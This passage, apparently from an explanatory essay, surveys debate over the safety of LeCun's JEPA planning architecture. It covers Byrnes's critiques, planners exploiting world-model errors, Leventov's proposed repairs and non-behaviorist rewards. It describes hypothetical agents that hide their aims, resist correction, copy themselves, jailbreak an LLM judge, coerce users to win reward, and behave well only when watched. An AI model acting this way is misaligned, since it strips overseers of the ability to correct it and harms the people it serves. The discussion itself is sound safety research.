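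The world model could therefore still compare ordinary plans when it could no longer compare plans that search had tuned to score well. Liu and colleagues trained another network to propose plans based on recorded behaviour, and used the world model only to choose among them. This gave a lower actual error, 20.2, than any amount of search they tested. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) takes a related approach, searching over realistic sequences of actions learned from data. In *AdaJEPA* (2026), the agent updates its world model after each action. That helps with recoverable mistakes, but not with the irreversible plans that worry Byrnes.

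None of these experiments tests LeCun's full cost module, which has a mixture of drives and a critic that predicts their future cost. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) comes somewhat closer by using learned values to guide planning, and reports better results on control tasks. The failures in these studies were harmless, such as a cube in the wrong place, and are not evidence that a capable agent would acquire dangerous aims. They do show that planners of LeCun's type can exploit errors in their learned parts.

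A critic's errors may be harder to catch than a world model's. If a cube isn't where the world model predicted, the agent can observe the error one step after acting. If the critic overrates a situation, the agent may notice nothing wrong when it gets there, and the critic can't be corrected until the costs it failed to predict occur.

### Penalising unfamiliar plans

An obvious safeguard is to penalize any plan that departs from what the agent knows. Byrnes sees "a kernel of a promising research direction" in this, but thinks the most obvious versions would cripple the agent's ability to learn, make new connections and do research. In July 2026 he predicted that people would be disappointed with the results and reduce the penalty until the original problem returned.

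The earlier made-up example shows the trade-off. Adding a penalty of 15 to every unfamiliar plan would make the agent choose a familiar one almost every time, bringing the average true cost back to about −1.8. But if one of the unfamiliar plans were a breakthrough with a true cost of −10, the agent would choose it about three times in ten without the penalty, because other plans with large errors often look even better. The penalty would reduce that to less than one time in twenty.

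One commenter proposed basing the penalty on the agent's uncertainty, by assuming that each plan is several standard deviations worse than it appears. The penalty would shrink as the agent learned more about an idea, so the agent would have a reason to look for a safe way to test it first. This requires a good measure of uncertainty. When Tian and colleagues tried to identify failing plans by how unfamiliar their predicted outcomes were, they did little better than guessing, because the search had found plans whose predicted outcomes looked normal. Penalising disagreement among five versions of the world model worked better, raising success on the wall task from 39% to 61%, but checking actions against predicted states raised it to 76%.

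### Reading the critic directly

In a footnote to his 2023 post, Byrnes raised the possibility that engineers could understand the trained critic well enough to check what the agent was aiming at. They would then not have to rely on the intrinsic cost being perfect, or on the critic having learned it correctly.

Byrnes has since warned against depending on interpretability, giving four reasons in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*. Some of what an AI learns may be very hard to describe, like the instincts of a charismatic salesperson. Careful study might explain one entry in the world model, but there would be millions. The agent would keep learning, so any analysis would go out of date. And a company that kept pausing its AI to repeat the analysis might lose to a more careless competitor. Byrnes still regards interpretability as a useful part of a larger plan.

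### Agents that do not optimise reward

Some researchers object that reinforcement learning doesn't produce agents that literally optimise their reward, so an argument about ruthless optimisers may not describe any real system. Byrnes accepted this premise in a July 2026 reply, but argued that an agent can make mistakes, have inconsistent preferences or want something other than its reward, and still not care whether people live or die. He added that having varied goals doesn't make an agent safer if kindness isn't one of them. In his view, an agent that wanted paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as bad for humanity as one that wanted only paperclips.

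Byrnes also considers an agent that happens to behave kindly at first, and so training reinforces its kindness. If the reward comes when a supervisor smiles, he expects the agent to end up wanting smiles, because the smile comes closer in time to the reward than the kind act does, predicts the reward more reliably, and may be an easier concept to learn.

The objection is weaker against LeCun's design than against agents that learn habits directly from reward, because LeCun's planner explicitly searches for the lowest computed cost. But if, as Byrnes replies, the agent's learned values can depart from its cost function in unpredictable ways, nobody can infer from the cost function that the agent will want something dangerous. Byrnes has to rely on instrumental convergence to reach that conclusion.

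### A planner hidden in the world model

Some safety researchers worry that the world model could contain a complete, hidden planning agent with aims of its own, called a mesa-optimiser. Byrnes thinks this is quite unlikely in model-based reinforcement learning and that designers could guard against it. His case against LeCun's design doesn't depend on it. He is concerned that the planner, critic and world model could all work normally and still produce a plan to kill people.

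One commenter thought the module names were misleading. The commenter argued that the actor and the critic would probably each develop a specialised model of the world and some ability to plan, and that values could easily leak into the world model unless designers worked to prevent it. Byrnes answered that he could call the reward function "function #5829" and still explain step by step why the algorithm would try to kill people. The commenter then agreed that some versions of the hidden planner were unlikely, but pointed to two more ordinary failures. The critic might never learn to estimate future cost well, and the actor might learn to pursue something other than what the critic favours. The second failure could happen in Mode 1, when LeCun's agent acts by reflex.

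Values could also enter the world model without any hidden agent. Agrawal and colleagues point out that developers often train world models on recordings of experts. A world model trained mostly on successful attempts might learn to predict success whatever the agent does. Its forecasts would then make bad plans look good, and engineers who inspected only the critic would not find the cause.

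## Replies, proposed repairs and the search for a better cost function

LeCun doesn't appear to have replied to Byrnes, so his side of the argument has to come from what he has told others. In August 2025 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people wouldn't be able to keep smarter machines submissive, and that researchers should give the machines something like a mother's care for her child. LeCun answered on LinkedIn that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of an approach he himself had advocated for years, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*.

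LeCun named empathy and submission to humans as guardrails, along with many simple rules, such as not running people over and not swinging an arm near them, especially while holding a kitchen knife. He compared these to animal instincts. He noted that evolution gave parents a drive to protect their offspring and that, as a side effect, humans and many other animals also look after helpless members of other species, even some they might otherwise eat.

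The simple rules are the strong part of this proposal, because ordinary sensors can check them. Submission is new, since LeCun's 2022 list of drives didn't include obedience, and it bears more directly on human control than a taste for company and praise. But he doesn't explain how to compute it. If the cost rose whenever the robot disobeyed an order, for instance, the robot could keep the cost low by staying out of earshot. The kindness of animals to other species shows that an innate drive can spread in a benign direction, but it isn't entirely reassuring, because designers would need to know beforehand which way theirs would spread.

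### Safety by engineering

LeCun has a better argument about method. After OpenAI set out in 2023 to solve alignment within four years, he objected that nobody "solves" the safety of turbojets, cars or rockets. Engineers make them reliable through "continuous & iterative refinement". He expected alignment to be manageable too, though he said this would remain speculation until somebody has a design for human-level AI. On this view, a bad cost function is an ordinary engineering fault that will show up in tests of the first, weak agents, and engineers will correct it before building stronger ones.

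In 2022, the AI researcher Ivan Vendrov thought that if the first transformative AI had LeCun's architecture, safety work would resemble that on self-driving cars. Engineers can understand and debug each of a car's components separately, but the components affect one another and operate in widely varying surroundings. Making the whole car safe therefore takes heavy, continuing investment in testing and backup systems.

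Vendrov was less optimistic about this than LeCun. He thought nobody could predict from a few simple drives whether an intelligent agent would behave safely, so avoiding catastrophe would depend mostly on the precautions of whoever deployed it. Byrnes found this too pessimistic. He replied that engineers can choose the drives and the training data, and that the most important factor is whether the agent is trying to cause a catastrophe. His view is closer to LeCun's than Vendrov's is, since Byrnes and LeCun both hope to make the agent safe through what they put in its cost module.

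### When the agent can foresee correction

Byrnes accepts that trial and error works well today. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* he calls it "the usual agent debugging loop". Programmers train an agent and watch what it does. If they don't like the result, they switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. For example, one agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners ran up points by spinning in circles while on fire. Its programmers could reward it for passing waypoints along the course, or remove the targets it was circling.

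Byrnes expects the correction loop to fail once an agent plans well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. Just as someone who thinks the cafeteria may be closed packs a lunch, an agent that thinks its programmers may edit it could hide its aims, gather resources and copy itself to another computer. The comparison with aircraft is weakest here, because an aircraft doesn't try to conceal its faults.

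The two sides also make different assumptions about warning signs. LeCun's approach depends on failures appearing while they are still small and on lessons from weak agents carrying over to strong ones. Byrnes grants, for the sake of argument, that early agents will bungle their deceptions and that people will notice. But he predicts that programmers would then train away the visible misbehaviour, congratulate themselves and build more competent agents.

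Byrnes argues that such fixes have worked in the past because they took away an agent's opportunities without needing to change its aims. A graduate student once evolved a program to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. It won by requesting moves so far away that the opposing program crashed. The student could patch this because the winning program had no information about the world outside the game and couldn't respond to the patch.

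Byrnes expects better demonstrations and higher profits for quite a while, then a rather sharp change once agents can outmanoeuvre their programmers. LeCun's argument holds only if that change is gradual, or at least leaves people able to recover from a mistake. Slower progress would give engineers more rounds of testing, but they would still need a way to correct an agent that behaves well only because they are watching.

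### Which problem to solve first

In the epilogue to his 2023 post, Byrnes addresses an imagined reader who sees nothing wrong with LeCun's brief treatment of motivation, because LeCun was writing a vision paper and treated everything else briefly too. Byrnes asks this reader to imagine a similar paper about bioengineering a new intelligent species, with only a few vague sentences on whether the species would care about people. He says that in that case researchers should "halt all other work on this research program" until they have solved the problem.

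One reason is that the problem might have no solution. Byrnes calls the existence of kind people a decent but not strong argument that it has one, because kindness might depend on growing up in a human body, among other humans, at human speed. Even if a solution exists, it might take much longer to find than everything else, and researchers could publish a recipe for capable, callous AI before anyone knew how to make a friendly one.

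LeCun's remark about needing a design first has some merit, since Byrnes himself was unsure what the intrinsic cost would take as its input, and a more complete system would settle that. But the 2022 paper was already detailed enough to raise the question of what to put in the cost module, and researchers can work on it without waiting for a better world model. LeCun's public statements also gave Byrnes the impression that LeCun opposed such work, and Byrnes asked him to correct that impression if it was wrong. LeCun's 2025 statement makes clear that he wants machines to have empathy, but not whether he thinks designing it is a research problem that should come first.

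### An altruism controller

Roman Leventov, who had commented on a draft of Byrnes's post, published a reply the same day, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*. (H-JEPA is the hierarchical version of LeCun's predictive network, which lets the agent plan at several levels of detail.) Leventov thinks it may be useful for an agent's social and selfish drives to conflict, since a totally obedient robot would be dangerous in the wrong hands. To keep the selfish drives from taking over, he adds a module called the Altruism Controller.

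The controller keeps statistics on how much the social drives contribute to each choice, compared with the agent's interest in power, resources and novelty. It learns the normal balance for each situation and level of planning. Practical motives usually decide how a robot opens a kitchen cabinet to find a knife, but its plan for the whole day should depend more on whether people will be happy at the end of it. When a plan is unusually selfish for its level, or the situation is entirely new, the controller makes the agent plan again at a higher level or has the configurator adjust the actor so that it proposes more sociable plans.

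Suppose the social drives normally account for 70% of the advantage of the delivery robot's plan for the day over the alternatives. A plan that owed 95% of its advantage to a fuller battery would trigger the controller, but a plan to keep the customers on heroin drips would not, because almost all of its advantage would come from their joy, company and praise. The controller can therefore detect an agent that neglects its social drives, but not one whose social drives are wrong. Leventov acknowledges that the controller could also fail unexpectedly, and that a robot able to tamper with itself could disable it.

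He also suggests changing the scoring itself by giving the critic many new components, each of which would learn to judge whether a plan meets human standards in one discipline, such as ethics, game theory or psychology. He admits that this would be very difficult, partly because people disagree about the standards. Byrnes replies that settling the disagreement wouldn't help. Even if only one person's opinion counted, say Alice's, he still wouldn't know "even vaguely" what code to write.

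Leventov also proposed that the upper levels of the world model should learn very slowly. He recalled a plan for separate networks to translate the model's internal states into readable text, though he wasn't sure it was in LeCun's paper. Engineers could then update their checks along with the model. But he thought the high-level concepts might have to stay almost fixed for five years at a time so that the public could get used to a new kind of mind, a restriction few companies would accept voluntarily.

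### Copying a language model's plans

Three weeks later, in *Aligning an H-JEPA agent*, Leventov tried to avoid writing ethics as code. He begins with an "exemplary actor", a system built around a language model much more powerful than those of 2023. Its developers give it approved textbooks on ethics, rationality and the sciences, along with tools such as software for protein folding. The system drafts a plan, then criticises and refines it.

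The finished plans then become training examples for the actor in LeCun's architecture. Leventov would build this actor as a GFlowNet, a network that learns to produce a variety of good answers instead of a single best one. The actor would also learn what to avoid from the early drafts. Otherwise it might merely learn to produce good-sounding explanations for any plan, including a self-serving one.

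This works only if the exemplary actor is already aligned. One reader asked why anybody who had such a system would use it to train a less interpretable one. The new agent might be faster, but Leventov conceded that training it could take months and cost billions of dollars or far more. By then the textbooks might be out of date, while the language model could read the new editions. He also concluded that the new agent couldn't train its own successors, so people would have to keep the powerful language model, with all its risks, indefinitely.

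A simpler repair would be to let a language model score the agent's plans. Byrnes argued against this in July 2026. He wrote that a resourceful person paid to spend years getting high scores from such a judge would become very good at jailbreaking it (finding inputs that get around its training). He expects a strong planner to do the same. Leventov's agent avoids the problem as long as it only copies plans, but would face it once it began searching for plans that scored better.

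### Silver and Sutton's adjustable reward

Byrnes extended his complaint beyond LeCun in a reply to Silver and Sutton, who proposed agents that learn mainly from experience and have a reward function that adapts to the user. If the user asked for help getting fitter, a network might compute the reward from heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, and change the formula if the user was unhappy with the results. Silver said such a system wouldn't cover the world in paperclips, because it would detect people's distress and change course.

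Byrnes lists unintended ways the agent could earn the fitness reward. It could strap the step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to sleep, or force the user to exercise on pain of death. Feedback wouldn't prevent this, since the agent could also force people to give good feedback. He adds that if the network were choosing among mixtures of 100 signals, it would be searching "a 100-dimensional snake pit", because every mixture would be dangerous.

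LeCun's configurator has the same limitation, because it can change the weights on the drives but can't add a good drive that is missing. Otherwise the two designs have opposite weaknesses, since LeCun's fixed cost function preserves its designers' mistakes, while Silver and Sutton's reward can improve with feedback, which gives the agent a reason to control that feedback. In either design, a reward that covered only the next hour would weaken the incentive to seize power, but it would also sacrifice the long-term planning that makes these agents attractive.

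In July 2026 Byrnes again grouped the three men together, listing LeCun's AMI Labs, Silver's Ineffable Intelligence and Sutton's Oak Lab among the efforts to build AGI in what he considers the most terrifying way. He also included brain research at his own employer, Astera. He cited his 2023 critique again for its example of a cost function that would have horrifying results if an agent ruthlessly optimised it. He wants people to stop making such systems more powerful until somebody finds a much better plan for making them friendly.

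### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Byrnes thinks few people are looking for such a plan. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, while the rest covers how to maximise it. Yet the choice of reward matters a great deal. The game-playing program AlphaZero gets +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and if a programmer swapped the signs, the same training would make it superhumanly good at losing.

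Byrnes's most distinctive idea is what he calls a non-behaviorist reward function. An ordinary reward depends on the agent's actions and their results, while a non-behaviorist reward also depends on what the agent is thinking, as measured inside its planning system. People seem to have something like this, since they can feel guilty just thinking about cheating a friend who would never find out.

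As an example with invented figures, suppose the delivery robot breaks a vase while nobody is looking. A reprimand adds 10 units to its cost function's output, and if it hides the pieces, there is a 20% chance that the owner finds out. Engineers have also installed a probe that adds 15 units whenever the robot plans to make somebody believe something it knows is false.

| Plan | Expected cost of reprimand | Cost from probe | Total |
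|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the owner | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Hide the pieces | 2 | 15 | 17 |

The probe leads the robot to admit what it did instead of hiding the pieces. LeCun's cost module could hold such a probe, though none of the drives he lists responds to the agent's own intentions. The probe would have the same problems as his social drives, since engineers would have to interpret internal numbers whose meaning shifts, and the planner might find a deception that the probe misses.

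### Human social drives as a model

Byrnes hopes to learn from the brain how to do better. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026), he reasons that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like machines probably can too, and if humans can't, "we're screwed no matter what". He therefore takes people's innate social and moral drives as a possible starting point. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* supports this approach, arguing that studying how the brain's hard-wired part trains the rest will yield some of the most relevant insights for alignment.

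Much of the argument depends on the word "sufficiently". When human drives produce kindness, they do so in people who grow up among others and depend on them. Byrnes expects that AIs could run a hundred times faster than a brain, in a million copies that share their thoughts. Human history offers no example of how social drives would hold up under those conditions.

Byrnes spent years on the neuroscience and has hypotheses about how social instincts work, but he says they need much more experimental data, including maps of the brain's wiring. In *Reward Function Design*, a December 2025 guide for newcomers, he asks what general principle keeps people from being ruthless and whether it would carry over to AI, and admits that he doesn't have all the answers.

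Even a reward function of the right form would have settings, such as the strength of each drive, that Byrnes thinks people could find only by trial and error. An AI that did well in the trials might still feel compassion for other AIs and none for humans. He believes a solution probably exists. But when Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, pressed him in early 2026 for his probability of doom from AI, he said 90%, with many caveats.

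### Well-behaved language models

Shapira had also become less sure that even an AI asked for a cup of coffee would go to extremes. His doubts came from using Claude Code, a programming agent built on a language model, which did long tasks well, stopped, and waited for the next instruction. If capable agents are already this friendly, Byrnes's expectation of callous agents looks odd.

Byrnes answers in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) that an AI can gain impressive abilities either by imitating people or by searching for actions that bring about a desired result. Language models get most of their ability from imitation. They learn to predict the next word of human writing, and the prediction directly becomes the output, so they pick up ordinary human decency along with everything else. An agent that chooses actions by search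 doesn't acquire decency this way. LeCun can't easily dispute this, because he too insists that his planner is a different kind of machine from a language model.

But developers increasingly train language models by reinforcement learning as well, rewarding them when a program confirms that an answer is correct. Byrnes argues in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, from July 2026, that this still contributes much less than imitation. He measures each contribution by how much it raises the chance of success at a task:

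bits = log₂(chance after training / chance before training)

In his made-up example, imitation raises the chance from 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ to 0.1%, a gain of 322 bits. Reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%, which adds only 10 bits but turns a useless system into a useful one.

One reader objected that bits don't measure importance, since most of what a model learns by imitation is facts, such as which pastry a certain bakery is known for, while a small amount of reinforcement learning might reshape its goals. Byrnes called the reader's general position very reasonable and agreed that he couldn't calculate how quickly such training would wear away a model's niceness. He still expects this to happen and thinks it has begun, since models already show some of the ruthlessness typical of reinforcement learning.

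Byrnes also believes that imitation alone will never produce superintelligence, so developers will eventually turn to search and reward. One objection is that language models have already settled the unit distance conjecture, a previously open problem in mathematics. He replied that experts could quickly understand the solution using ideas they already had, whereas humanity built whole sciences over centuries with no one to copy. This reply becomes harder to defend as models go further beyond what people have written.

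The growth of reinforcement learning thus weakens Byrnes's argument that today's models behave well because they learned by imitation, and makes his larger prediction easier to test. If models became more ruthless as reinforcement learning made up more of their training, LeCun would have more reason to worry about an agent that plans by search from the start. If they stayed friendly even when most of their ability came from reward, Byrnes would have to explain why, and designers of cost functions could study what kept them friendly.
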